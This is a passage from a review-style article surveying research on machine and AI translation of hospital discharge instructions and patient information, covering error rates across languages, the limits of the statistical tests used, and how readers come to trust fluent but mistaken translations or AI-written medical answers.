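The scorers judged that more than half of the professionally translated Chinese documents, and about a third of the Somali ones, contained an error that could affect care. Other studies have also found faults in professional translations. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2016), the human Chinese translator was much more accurate than Google Translate, but the human Spanish translator was not significantly better, and one of the Spanish translator's sentences could have had a negative effect on patients. In a study by Brewster and colleagues at Boston Children's Hospital, raters who did not know the translations' source gave the professional ones an average overall quality score of 3.6 out of 5 in Armenian and 3.5 in Bengali.

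Some of these faults may be matters of opinion. In the Seattle study, only one person scored each section, so we cannot tell how often a second rater would have agreed. Brewster and colleagues had six to eight raters per language and found only moderate agreement in five of their six languages, perhaps partly because the raters spoke different dialects.

Even so, a hospital's human translators also make errors, so the fair standard for machine translation is whether it does about as well as they do, not whether it is error-free. In Seattle, it came close to that standard in Spanish but fell far short in Somali.

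### Amharic, Tigrinya and other languages with little training text

Like Seattle's neural system, ChatGPT-4o did poorly in Somali. Brewster and colleagues tested the language model on 20 real discharge texts, and its Somali and Armenian translations compared worst with the professional ones. The Armenian translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, against 3.6 for the professional ones. Raters choosing their favourite Somali version picked ChatGPT's only 14% of the time.

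The amount of digital text available for training the software is only a rough guide to how well it handles a language, although researchers usually blame poor results on a shortage. ChatGPT-4o scored about as well as the professionals in Bengali, which is also usually classified as short of digital text, while the Seattle system did badly in Chinese despite the plentiful text. Martos and colleagues point out that Chinese sentences are built very differently from English ones. A hospital would have to test the software in each language before relying on it.

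Harborview's translators had not seen the English but could still tell that something was wrong with the Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali translations, which contained nonsense and invented words. This is consistent with the low fluency scores for Somali at Seattle Children's. Jue (2026) describes the Harborview exercise as a small experiment with phrases and gives no error rates. She advises clinicians not to use these tools unless a certified translator verifies the result. As an alternative to sending instructions to a translation team, she suggests going through them in front of the patient with a phone or video interpreter.

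In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) studied Google Translate's errors in Amharic and Tigrinya, which are spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea. They used it to translate 500 sentences into each language, half from World Health Organization articles and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers judged the translations, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their judgments. About 47% of the discharge sentences and 39% of the general health sentences failed to preserve the meaning. The team deliberately included many sentences that had changed badly when Google translated them back into English, so these rates are not typical of everyday use.

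The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. In Tigrinya, "antibiotics" consistently became "insecticide", so one patient would have read that the hospital had given them insecticide by drip and was sending them home with more to take by mouth. Tigrinya translations also changed "fever" to "coughing" and "diarrhea" to "vomiting". An Amharic sentence omitted the word "amoxicillin", so it told the patient to take 500 mg twice a day without naming the drug. "Strict non-weight bearing" became "strict weight bearing". A patient told to alert the doctor about a weight of more than 5 pounds would have read 5 kilograms, more than twice as much.

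Many patients would question the insecticide or the missing drug name, but "coughing" makes sense in a list of warning signs, and so does "kilograms" in an instruction about weight. Even in languages where machine translation often reads badly, readers cannot detect some dangerous errors from the wording. Nigatu and colleagues did not score fluency, so their study cannot show how common such errors are.

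They also tried translating through Arabic, which is related to both languages and which Google handles better. This helped with some ambiguous English. For example, Google no longer translated a disease that was "progressing" as one that was improving. But it still translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide", most likely because it had not learned the Tigrinya medical term and going through Arabic could not supply it.

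### Results from 2026

Several studies published in 2026 found better translations into less common languages, although some tested models that were already old. Wu and colleagues had emergency physicians write discharge instructions on four topics, then tested three systems' translations into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 made no potentially harmful errors, while Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot made five in total. ChatGPT-4 was also significantly better than Google Translate in Albanian. Because the study tested so few texts, ChatGPT-4 could still make harmful errors often enough to matter in a busy hospital.

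*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four much newer models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models translated 22 standard leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages and then back into English. Software scored how closely the final English matched the original's meaning, from 0 to 1. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, the two languages with the least training text, averaged 0.952. Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese averaged 0.948, and the difference was not statistically significant.

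This is encouraging, but the score is a weak test of safety. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss an invented dose or the difference between "take" and "do not take". It also favours literal translation. Professional translations put through the same process scored 0.92 to 0.94, below Claude Opus 4.5's 0.987, probably because Claude stayed closer to the English wording while professionals often rephrase. When the team instead scored how closely the models matched the professional translations, Tagalog and Haitian Creole did fall behind the other languages, with 0.837 against 0.879. The study did not include Somali, Amharic or Tigrinya, and it tested polished leaflets, which are easier to translate than the instructions doctors write.

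De Jesus and Nunes (2026), in *Labadain-MedQA*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate medical questions and answers into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. They gave it ten sample translations as a guide and used a second pass to correct the spelling. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals then rated 100 of Gemini's translations alongside professional ones, without knowing which were which. Gemini's translations scored 4.18 for medical accuracy and the professional ones 4.53. For fluency, the scores were 3.86 and 4.33.

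Gemini was further behind in fluency (0.47 points) than in accuracy (0.35). The Spanish results in Seattle show the same pattern, with a gap of 0.38 in fluency and 0.08 in adequacy. In both cases the machine's wording fell further short than its content, which is the opposite of the fluent but inaccurate text that people fear. These are averages, so an individual Tetun answer could still be fluent and wrong.

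The choice of model may matter as much as the language. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) examined medical answers written in Hausa, a West African language, rather than translations. Two fluent speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, on a scale where 2 was correct and −1 actively harmful. Five small models that can run on local computers averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. One of the leading commercial models fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa. A clinic that runs a small model on its own machines cannot assume that good results from the largest models apply to its own.

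## Blinded raters who took machine translation for professional work

The Seattle raters marked the machine's Spanish down for its wording but found it about as accurate as the professionals'. Another team got similar results in Spanish and also asked its raters to guess how each translation was produced. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, an abstract from the May 2026 meeting of the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, reports that the raters "frequently" mistook machine translations for professional ones.

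The team randomly sampled 53 sets of instructions written by emergency clinicians, each 100 to 500 words long, and left the spelling and grammar mistakes in. Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and professional medical interpreters each translated all 53 into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese, producing 477 translations. Professional interpreters who did not know who or what had produced each translation then scored it from 1 to 5 on fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of any errors. Agreement between the raters was high.

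The team used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.5 points. If the confidence interval for the difference stays inside the margin, they call the new method non-inferior. This means it is "not substantially worse" (*Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*), though it may still be somewhat worse.

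Both systems passed for adequacy, meaning and severity in all three languages. They passed for fluency in Chinese but not in Spanish or Portuguese. The systems and the interpreters did not differ significantly in how often they made clinically significant errors. But the abstract doesn't give the error rates, so "no significant difference" could mean 2% against 2%, or 2% against 13%.

### What the tests can miss

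The margin of 0.5 points is much wider than the 0.2 that Martos and colleagues used in Seattle. With the wider margin, Seattle's machine translations into Spanish would have passed for adequacy, meaning and severity and narrowly failed for fluency, as in the 2026 study. The Chinese ones would still have failed on all four scores, so the margin does not explain why Chinese did so much better in 2026. The software was different, and the human standard may have been weaker and so easier to match. If the abstract uses "interpreters" strictly, the machine translations were compared with those of people who mainly work with speech.

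An average severity score can also hide a few dangerous translations. If all 53 of the interpreters' Spanish translations scored 5, and the machine's did too except for three that scored 1, the machine's average would be only 0.23 points lower. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would reach about 0.48, so the machine would pass, even though about one patient in 18 would have gone home with a translation containing the worst kind of error.

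Counting the errors directly avoids this problem, but 53 documents are too few to detect anything except a very large difference. If the interpreters had made a clinically significant error in one Spanish document and the machine in seven others, the usual test for paired documents would give p = 0.07, and the team would have had to report no significant difference. Pooling the three languages would help, but it could hide a problem in one of them.

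Even a perfect record on 53 documents would leave some doubt about the true error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, gives a rule of thumb that if none of n patients in a trial had a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. For 53 documents, that limit is 5.7%. It is far higher for ChatGPT-4's clean record, because Wu and colleagues tested only a few texts.

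### Claude's Spanish translations in Boston

At a Boston emergency department, Carreras Tartak and colleagues took 100 random free-text instructions from the second half of 2024 and had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate them into Spanish, using a prompt they had refined on smaller batches. Two native Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified medical interpreters scored the results from 1 to 5 on completeness, fluency, meaning, severity and overall quality. Any score of 3 or less counted as substandard and triggered a further review.

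A reviewer objected once, to *conmoción cerebral* as a translation of "concussion", and further review accepted it as one of several correct terms. Average scores ranged from 4.8 for fluency to 5.0 for completeness and severity.

The paper gives no statistic for how well the reviewers agreed. The doctors' and interpreters' averages were never more than 0.1 points apart, but when nearly every score is a 5, averages will match even if the reviewers disagree about which few translations are faulty. The set also included no professional translations, so the scores could partly reflect generous reviewers. In Brewster and colleagues' 2025 study at Boston Children's Hospital, linguists gave professional Spanish translations only 4.3 for adequacy. The two studies used different panels, so it would be rash to conclude that Claude beats professionals.

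None of the 100 translations was unacceptable, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be up to 3%. *Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026) reports a follow-up pilot in which 43 Spanish-speaking emergency patients received a translation by the same model along with their routine instructions. A Spanish-speaking doctor checked each translation within 24 hours, by which time a patient might already have acted on it. The doctor found one clinically significant error (2.3%), in which "driving" was translated as *conducción*, which can also mean "conduction". With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 12%.

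### Pediatric instructions in 2024 and what later work changed

The favourable results for Spanish go back at least to *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), in which ChatGPT-4, Google Translate and professional services translated 20 standardized instructions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole. The eight raters were practising clinicians and native speakers with no qualifications in translation, as O'Sullivan, Gaddum and Lee (2024) point out in *Use of AI to enhance written information in paediatric settings*.

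In Spanish and Portuguese, ChatGPT and Google scored about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, raters found a potentially clinically significant error in 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations and 23.3% of Google's, compared with 8.3% of the professional ones. Raters chose the professional version as their favourite 48% of the time in Haitian Creole and 43% in Portuguese, but only 15% in Spanish, less than half the rate expected from choosing at random among the three versions.

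Commenting on these results in Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024), Brewster said it was too early to endorse clinical use. The same article attributes the preferences to patients, but clinicians made the choices.

Later studies tested text that doctors had actually written instead of standardized text, and the result for Spanish was similar. Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, compared GPT-4o with professionals on 20 sets of personalized pediatric instructions. Three professional translators rated the quality on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 1.6 points (90% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.5), well within the 5-point margin that the team had set. The interval excludes zero, so there probably was a difference, but one too small for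 the team to consider important. The translators preferred GPT-4o's version in 52% of ratings, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The evidence is less settled for Portuguese. The 2026 meeting study supports the earlier finding, but Carreras Tartak, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) got a worse result in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate in Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. They asked fluent speakers of 26 languages yes-or-no questions about translated instructions for three invented visits. Google Translate scored 95% overall but less than 90% in Portuguese, French, Amharic, Oromo and Yoruba. French and Portuguese have plenty of digital text, and the team found no category of language that predicted the score.

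The 2025 Boston study covered more languages. ChatGPT-4o matched the professionals in Spanish and did well in Bengali, but it generally scored below them in Arabic and Chinese and did badly in Armenian and Somali. The pattern is more complicated than the 2024 split between two European languages and Haitian Creole suggested.

### Whether readers can tell machine from professional translation

The word "frequently" in the 2026 abstract does not show how well the raters could tell machine translations from professional ones. Suppose they called 60% of the machine translations professional. They were only guessing if they also called 60% of the professional translations professional, but if that second figure was 95%, they could recognise human work fairly well and were still often fooled.

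In a study outside medicine, *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers compare human and AI translations of long excerpts from 15 novels. After reading only one version, the readers judged it to be human in 14 of 30 cases when it was AI and in 18 of 30 when it was human, a difference that chance could easily produce. After reading both versions, they correctly identified the AI translation in 17 of 30 comparisons. 8 of the 20 guesses they made with high confidence were wrong.

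These readers could still see differences in quality. When they compared short passages side by side, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgments. But in 28 of the 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, they believed the version they preferred was the human one. This included all 11 cases in which they preferred the machine translation. Some relied on folk beliefs, such as the idea that AI avoids swearing. If patients reason in the same way, they will assume that a person translated a well-written discharge sheet.

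The interpreters in the 2026 study could score machine text lower for fluency and still take it for professional work, partly because the fluency scores of individual translations vary much more than the averages differ. In Seattle, the average scores for machine and professional Spanish were 0.38 points apart, while the scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rater who guessed "machine" whenever fluency was below the midpoint between the averages would be right only about 58% of the time.

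AI models also have trouble telling machine translation from human translation. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, asked several models to classify single translated sentences without the originals. On English text from World Health Organization courses, Claude Opus 4 labelled 90% of the human translations as human, but also 84% of the machine translations. It did better in Spanish, where the figures were 82% and 41%. Purpose-built classifiers worked well on the legislative text and translation systems they had been trained on, but missed far more machine translations when the text was medical. Machine translations were easier to detect in longer passages and when they were poor.

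### When the resemblance matters

A patient who trusts a machine translation is making no mistake if it is as accurate as a professional one. Patients rarely check professional translations either, and they have no reason to be more suspicious of equally good machine translations. That suspicion could lead them to ignore correct instructions. For Spanish, the case is fairly strong, since several panels using different scales found the two about equal on average. In the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong says she thinks medicine is moving toward a point where withholding machine translation in low-risk situations will do more harm than using it.

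All of this depends on the error rates being equal, which raters' guesses about the source cannot establish. The rates differed in a randomised study in London, *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 121 Bengali- or Sylheti-speaking volunteers a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer, translated either by a professional or by Google Translate. An independent assessor who did not know which was which found one critical error in the professional version and 11 in the machine's. One of the machine's errors turned a statement that the medicine would kill myeloma cells into an instruction for the patient to kill them.

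The two groups still gave similar ratings for how clear the language was (p = 0.74). As with the rare errors, a non-significant result in a study of this size does not prove that the booklets seemed the same to readers. Readers also struggled with both versions, and only about 16% understood that the treatment would not cure the disease. But each volunteer, like a patient, saw only one translation, and there is no sign that the extra errors bothered them.

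The London result may not apply to Bengali in general, because ChatGPT-4o matched the professionals in that language in Boston. But it suggests that the riskiest translations for a trusting reader are those that read well and still contain serious errors. Volunteers found the machine-translated Bengali booklet as clear as the professional version, though it had 11 times as many critical errors. The risk is lower with Spanish machine translation, which has few errors, and with the Seattle system's Somali, which read too badly for many errors to go unnoticed.

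Even in Spanish, readers can't detect some of the remaining errors from the wording alone. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a Colorado study in which clinicians found mistakes in medication instructions, negation and urgency that automated scores often missed. Yanjun Gao, one of the researchers, gives the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food". Both are well-formed sentences, and a professional translator who made the same mistake would produce the same text.

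The interpreters in the 2026 study could misjudge who had produced a translation and still mark it down for an error such as a changed dose. A patient who reads only Spanish would have no way to catch that error. Khoong wants hospitals to tell patients and clinicians about the risk of error so that they can decide for themselves. A label would show patients that software produced the translation, which they can no longer tell from the prose, but it wouldn't show them which lines might be wrong.

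## How people who read only the translation respond to errors

The claim that fluency errors damage trust more than adequacy errors comes from a small online survey of American adults, reported in *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018). The researchers had expected the opposite, because in an earlier experiment on face recognition, people lost more trust in a computer's suggestions when they had accepted a wrong one than when they had rejected it. They thought a fluent translation that turned out to be wrong would disappoint readers in the same way.

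Each participant read five machine-translated news passages. After each one, they rated their trust in the translation and in the system, then saw a human translation and rated both again. Everyone saw the same good translations for the first three passages and the last. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that read well but gave the wrong meaning. Before seeing the human version, participants chose which of two opposite meanings the passage had. Martindale and Carpuat kept only the people in the misleading group who chose the wrong meaning.

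After the clumsy passage, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, then recovered as soon as people read the next good translation. After the misleading passage it fell by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. The difference between the two falls was probably not due to chance, at least for these two passages (p is about 0.03, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads).

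Oddly, seeing the human translation did not lower the misleading group's trust, on average, in the passage that had misled them. Their average trust was 3.00 before and 3.11 after. Perhaps they didn't mind the error, but it seems likelier that many never noticed that the two versions disagreed. Martindale and Carpuat raise this possibility, since they had not checked whether anyone understood the human version. Patients are worse off because they don't usually get a correct version to compare.

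The survey also probably did not compare fluency with adequacy. It used one passage for each type of error, and the disfluent passage was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers got its meaning wrong. Trust also dipped in all three groups after the third passage, which raters had scored as both fluent and accurate but which participants seem to have found confusing. Participants may have been reacting to how hard a passage was to understand, whatever the cause. They also had nothing to lose by trusting a bad translation of a news story.

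### What makes a translation believable

*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021), a follow-up study, defines believability as how likely a reader without the original thinks it is that the translation means the same as the source. Sixty-three professional translators evaluated machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. They scored fluency and believability from the English alone, then looked at the source text and scored adequacy.

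Believability had a correlation of 0.94 with fluency, which supports the idea that readers judge a translation largely by its style. Its correlation with adequacy was 0.73. This is evidence against the idea that style usually deceives readers, because their guesses about accuracy were right more often than not.

Readers also used common sense. They still found about 7% of the more fluent translations hard to believe, often because the content made no sense, as in "the only natural thing is that my son is the vending machine". Readers would probably also doubt the Seattle error that warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery, but they might believe the one about checking a "test tube".

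Depending on the language, 19% to 26% of the translations with below-average adequacy had above-average believability, which makes them likely to mislead. The share was highest for Arabic, which had by far the most training text. Martindale and colleagues suggest that more training text may make a system better overall but its remaining errors more convincing. Korean and Farsi don't fit this pattern neatly, since Korean had less training text but a slightly higher share of misleading translations. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often a hospital's software would mislead people, because the scoring was relative and the team deliberately chose systems that would make plenty of errors. The judges were professional translators, who probably doubt a sentence sooner than a worried parent does.

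### Choosing pictures in a museum

Neither study looked at what people do with a bad translation. Martindale and Carpuat later worked on one that did, the experiment by Xiao and colleagues at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington. There, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They saw four of her messages, each in Spanish with an English translation below it. For each message, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place she described, and said how confident they were. Then they learned whether they had chosen correctly.

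The first and fourth translations were correct. The second and third contained errors, and any one visitor saw errors of only one type:

- A fluency error that didn't affect the choice. "I looked at the children's bros in the library room" should have had "books", but the right picture was still obvious.
- A harmless adequacy error. A message about several small screens became "There were several girls in glasses." One picture showed a globe of screens with women in glasses on them and the other showed a video of someone talking, so a visitor who believed the English still chose correctly.
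- A misleading adequacy error. The English was again "There were several girls in glasses", but now the right picture showed a wall of framed screens, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a girl in glasses. A visitor who believed the English chose the wrong picture.

What visitors noticed depended on how much Spanish they knew. In the table, "noticed" means they rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones.

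| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Misleading errors lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed bad wording but missed wrong meanings, as the 2018 survey would predict. Visitors who knew no Spanish, the closest match to patients who can read only the translation, did not give lower ratings even for fluency errors. This is puzzling because native English speakers had caught those errors in a pretest by reading the English alone.

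The small sample may be part of the reason. Only about 21 visitors with no Spanish saw each type of error, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It was large enough to detect a strong one, since about 12 fluent Spanish speakers per error type were enough to show that they noticed errors. The Spanish on the screen may also have made people hesitate to judge. Someone who reads that white speakers were "hanging from the aol" (it should say "tree") may wonder whether an aol is something Spanish they have never heard of. A patient could likewise assume that an odd phrase in a discharge sheet is a medical term.

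Visitors' confidence in their choices did not vary significantly with the type of error. On average, they were about as confident after a misleading translation as after a correct one, so their confidence was little help in telling which translations to distrust.

### Relying on a translation without believing it

Xiao and colleagues think that visitors without Spanish followed the translation because they had no way to assess it and did not know what else to do, rather than because the fluent English convinced them. Two of the results fit this explanation. Visitors with less Spanish rated the translations lower overall and were less confident in their choices. They followed the translation even though they seem to have been more doubtful than the Spanish speakers.

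Visitors had to pick a picture, could not ask anyone what the message said, and could read only the English text. Following a translation they half believed was therefore sensible, and some of what looks like over-reliance came from the study's design. Xiao and colleagues asked visitors how they had evaluated the translations but not why they had followed them, so their explanation remains a plausible inference.

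Visitors who had lost points because of misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but the comparison didn't help those who could not read Spanish well.

A warning that the text may be wrong would help an overconfident reader but would add little for one who already has doubts. A doubtful reader needs another source of information, such as a phone number to call or a person who can read both the original and the translation.

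At the end of the museum study, visitors rated their willingness to use the tool again from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after misleading adequacy errors and 3.00 after harmless ones. Both lower averages differed significantly from 3.00 but not from each other. The study therefore did not replicate the 2018 finding that wrong meanings reduce trust less than bad wording does.

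The likely reason is that museum visitors who picked the wrong picture were told so within seconds. Visitors who saw harmless adequacy errors mostly picked the right picture and had no reason to suspect an error. People's willingness to reuse the tool seems to have depended on whether they found out about an error, and fluency errors are the ones that many readers can find without help.

However, the scores only weakly support any theory. The largest gap is 0.19 points, and a gap of 0.10 counted as significant while one of 0.09 did not. No group saw four correct translations, so there is no baseline for measuring how much any of the errors lowered willingness.

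### How far the museum resembles a hospital

Patients seldom get the feedback that the museum visitors got. A mother who gives her child a medicine twice a day instead of three times may see the child recover slowly and never connect this with the translation. If people lose trust in a tool only when they discover its errors, patients could go on trusting an unreliable one for years.

Other differences make it hard to say whether patients would do better or worse than the visitors. Nobody's health depended on finding the lost item, and people might read more carefully when their health is at stake. But visitors who volunteer for an experiment in a language museum may already be unusually careful readers, as Xiao and colleagues point out. The visitors were also well, and nine in ten reported high proficiency in English, the language of the translations. Each message was one short sentence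 about a familiar place, whereas a discharge sheet is longer and more technical, and its reader may be in pain or have had little schooling.

Patients know things about their own illness that could expose an error, and unlike the museum visitors, they can ask someone. Many also read some English, but museum visitors who knew some Spanish still missed the misleading errors, which suggests that a little knowledge of the source language does not protect readers much.

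### Tests of what readers understood

Direct evidence from patients is scarce. In a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) criticizes evaluations for focusing on text quality and neglecting whether patients understand the text and act correctly. Two studies from 2026 did test understanding, but both used stand-ins for patients.

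The London trial of the Bengali myeloma booklet compared a machine translation with a professional one. The machine translation had 11 critical errors and failed the standard of a professional translation diploma, which the professional translation met. But Hibbs and colleagues found almost no difference in what readers learned. The main test was whether readers understood that the treatment would prolong life but not cure the disease. Ten of 61 readers of the machine translation understood this (16.4%), as did 9 of 60 readers of the professional one (15%). The two groups also did not differ significantly in how confident they felt about explaining myeloma to a relative.

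The trial does not show that the errors were harmless, because so few people understood the professional version that errors could do little to lower comprehension. Only 44% of all readers correctly answered a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure myeloma completely, fewer than guessing would produce (blank answers counted as wrong). The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. It does show that readers can fail to understand an accurate translation, even when the English original was written to be easy to read.

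Readers did better once someone explained the treatment to them. One to two weeks later, 91 of the volunteers attended a simulated consultation with a doctor and an interpreter. Afterward, 60% of those who also had a professionally translated bilingual consent form understood that the treatment was not a cure, compared with 35% of those whose form was only in English. A spoken explanation and a good written translation seem to work better together, which matters for hospitals that provide an interpreter but give patients written information only in English.

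In the other test, from Hiroshima, Ako, Sugawara and colleagues gave 24 Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Burmese speakers information about three medicines that Google had translated from Japanese (*Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages*, 2026). Participants rated how well they understood it and then answered questions about what each medicine does, its side effects and when to take it.

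People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how accurately they answered. The Indonesian speakers gave some of the highest ratings, but they chose wrong answers about the effects and use of two medicines, one for coughs and one for nausea, more often than the other groups. For the painkiller loxoprofen, however, five of the seven Indonesian speakers correctly answered that it should be taken only when symptoms appear, while six of the seven Vietnamese speakers chose "other".

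These comparisons are weak evidence because each language had only five to seven participants. Google had also translated the questions, and no native speaker had checked them, so a participant could have understood the medical information but misread the question. Ako and colleagues did not have anyone judge the accuracy of the translations, so there is no way to tell which wrong answers came from translation errors.

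Still, the Hiroshima and London results both count against the common practice of asking patients whether a translated sheet is clear, because the nurse learns only how it reads. The nurse would learn more by asking the patient to explain when to take each medicine, provided that someone can understand the reply.

### Why families use tools they doubt

Interviews with parents support Xiao and colleagues' explanation for their museum visitors. For *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and 20 parents and other caregivers, who used 11 languages between them. The caregivers used Google Translate for after-visit instructions, forms and messages from the clinic. One Spanish speaker photographed her daughter's medicine instructions to find out how many times a day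 to give the dose.

Few of these readers seem to have thought the tool reliable. An Uzbek speaker said anything from Google Translate needed double- and triple-checking. A Mandarin speaker wanted someone to compare its output with a correct version, because "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not". A Pashto speaker whose daughter had severe tooth pain put everything through Google Translate when no interpreter was available, and called it "our only option". These people preferred human interpreters and translators and used the software when they couldn't get one, not because its fluent output had convinced them to trust it.

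Ficerai-Garland and colleagues also heard of families who switched to Google Translate in the middle of a visit because the telephone interpreter was inaudible or seemed to be making mistakes. Trust in the software depended partly on how it compared with the other options available.

For *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, Tse, Squires and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers of children with chronic conditions, who read test results and doctors' notes on a California children's hospital's website. Fourteen used machine translation. One of them read that their son had a very serious liver problem, and was badly frightened before learning that the translation was wrong. All 20 caregivers still wanted a translation function built into the website.

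The liver story came to light because the error was alarming and the parent looked for more information. A mistranslation that made a serious result sound normal would have given the parent no reason to look. Researchers can't use interviews to count such errors, because the people misled by them don't know it. For the same reason, caregivers will underestimate how often the software fails.

When people who read only the translation want a second opinion, they usually ask someone who reads both languages. For *Google Translate is our best friend here* (2025), researchers asked migrants in the Netherlands how a newly arrived person should deal with a vaccination letter, a conversation at the vaccination centre and a health questionnaire. The migrants most often suggested machine translation, and often suggested it first, but they combined it with other methods, such as asking people in their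 community to check the result. When a translated notice was unclear, older Mandarin-speaking immigrants in Canada sent a photograph of it to relatives or friends, according to *Smartphones as a gateway to independence and adaptation*.

This gives patients an option that the museum visitors lacked, but they tend to use it when the output looks wrong. A patient who takes an unclear notice to their daughter may not take her a clear one with the wrong date. Fluency could do the most damage here, by making people who are willing to check a translation think that they don't need to.

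Relatives cannot always translate well either. Half of the caregivers Tse and colleagues interviewed often asked their children or other family members to translate, and one said that his or her son found the names of medicines hard. US rules bar hospitals from relying on a patient's accompanying child for this work, but at home there may be nobody else to ask.

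## AI-written medical answers and draft replies in the reader's own language

Patients who ask a chatbot medical questions in their own language face no language barrier, and neither do doctors who edit AI-drafted replies to patients. If polished text misleads these readers too, a language barrier can't be the cause. Patients can check an answer only against general knowledge and the internet, while doctors can use their medical training and the patient's record.

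### Laypeople judging doctors' answers and AI answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients' questions. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, answer the same questions. Four doctors rated each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and the team used these ratings to class 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

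Online participants each read ten question-and-answer pairs, drawn at random from 30 with doctors' answers, 30 with high-accuracy AI answers and 30 with low-accuracy AI answers. They imagined themselves as the patient and didn't know whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer.

| Average ratings by 96 laypeople | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
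| Understood it (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Found it trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' for validity and trust, and the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors'. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Participants rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time and rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

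An answer could be classed as "low accuracy" without any doctor calling it wrong. The team gave three points for a yes, two for a maybe and one for a no, and classed any total of nine or less as low, so an answer with three maybes and a yes fell in the low group. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other doctors rated AI and HealthTap answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas doctors who knew the source rated the AI lower. A blind panel might have put some of the low-accuracy answers in the high group. Participants who rated those answers as highly as a doctor's may therefore have been less mistaken than the paper's title suggests.

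It is harder to say whether fluency earned the AI its good ratings. Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in the answers' length, emotional tone or reading ease, and concluded that language could not explain the ratings. But their reading-ease formula counts only the length of words and sentences, not spelling or grammar errors, and some of the doctors typed badly. One doctor's advice to a football player on taping his hands includes "iif", "circulaiton" and "you can gt", while GPT-3's reply to the same question has no such slips. Participants also reported understanding the doctors' answers less well. Cleaner writing may therefore have helped the weaker AI answers rate as well as the doctors'. However, the doctors' answers had other faults too, and one began by telling the patient what was wrong with the question. Rerunning the experiment with the doctors' spelling corrected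 would have shown how much the typing mattered.

### Doctors editing drafts that contained errors

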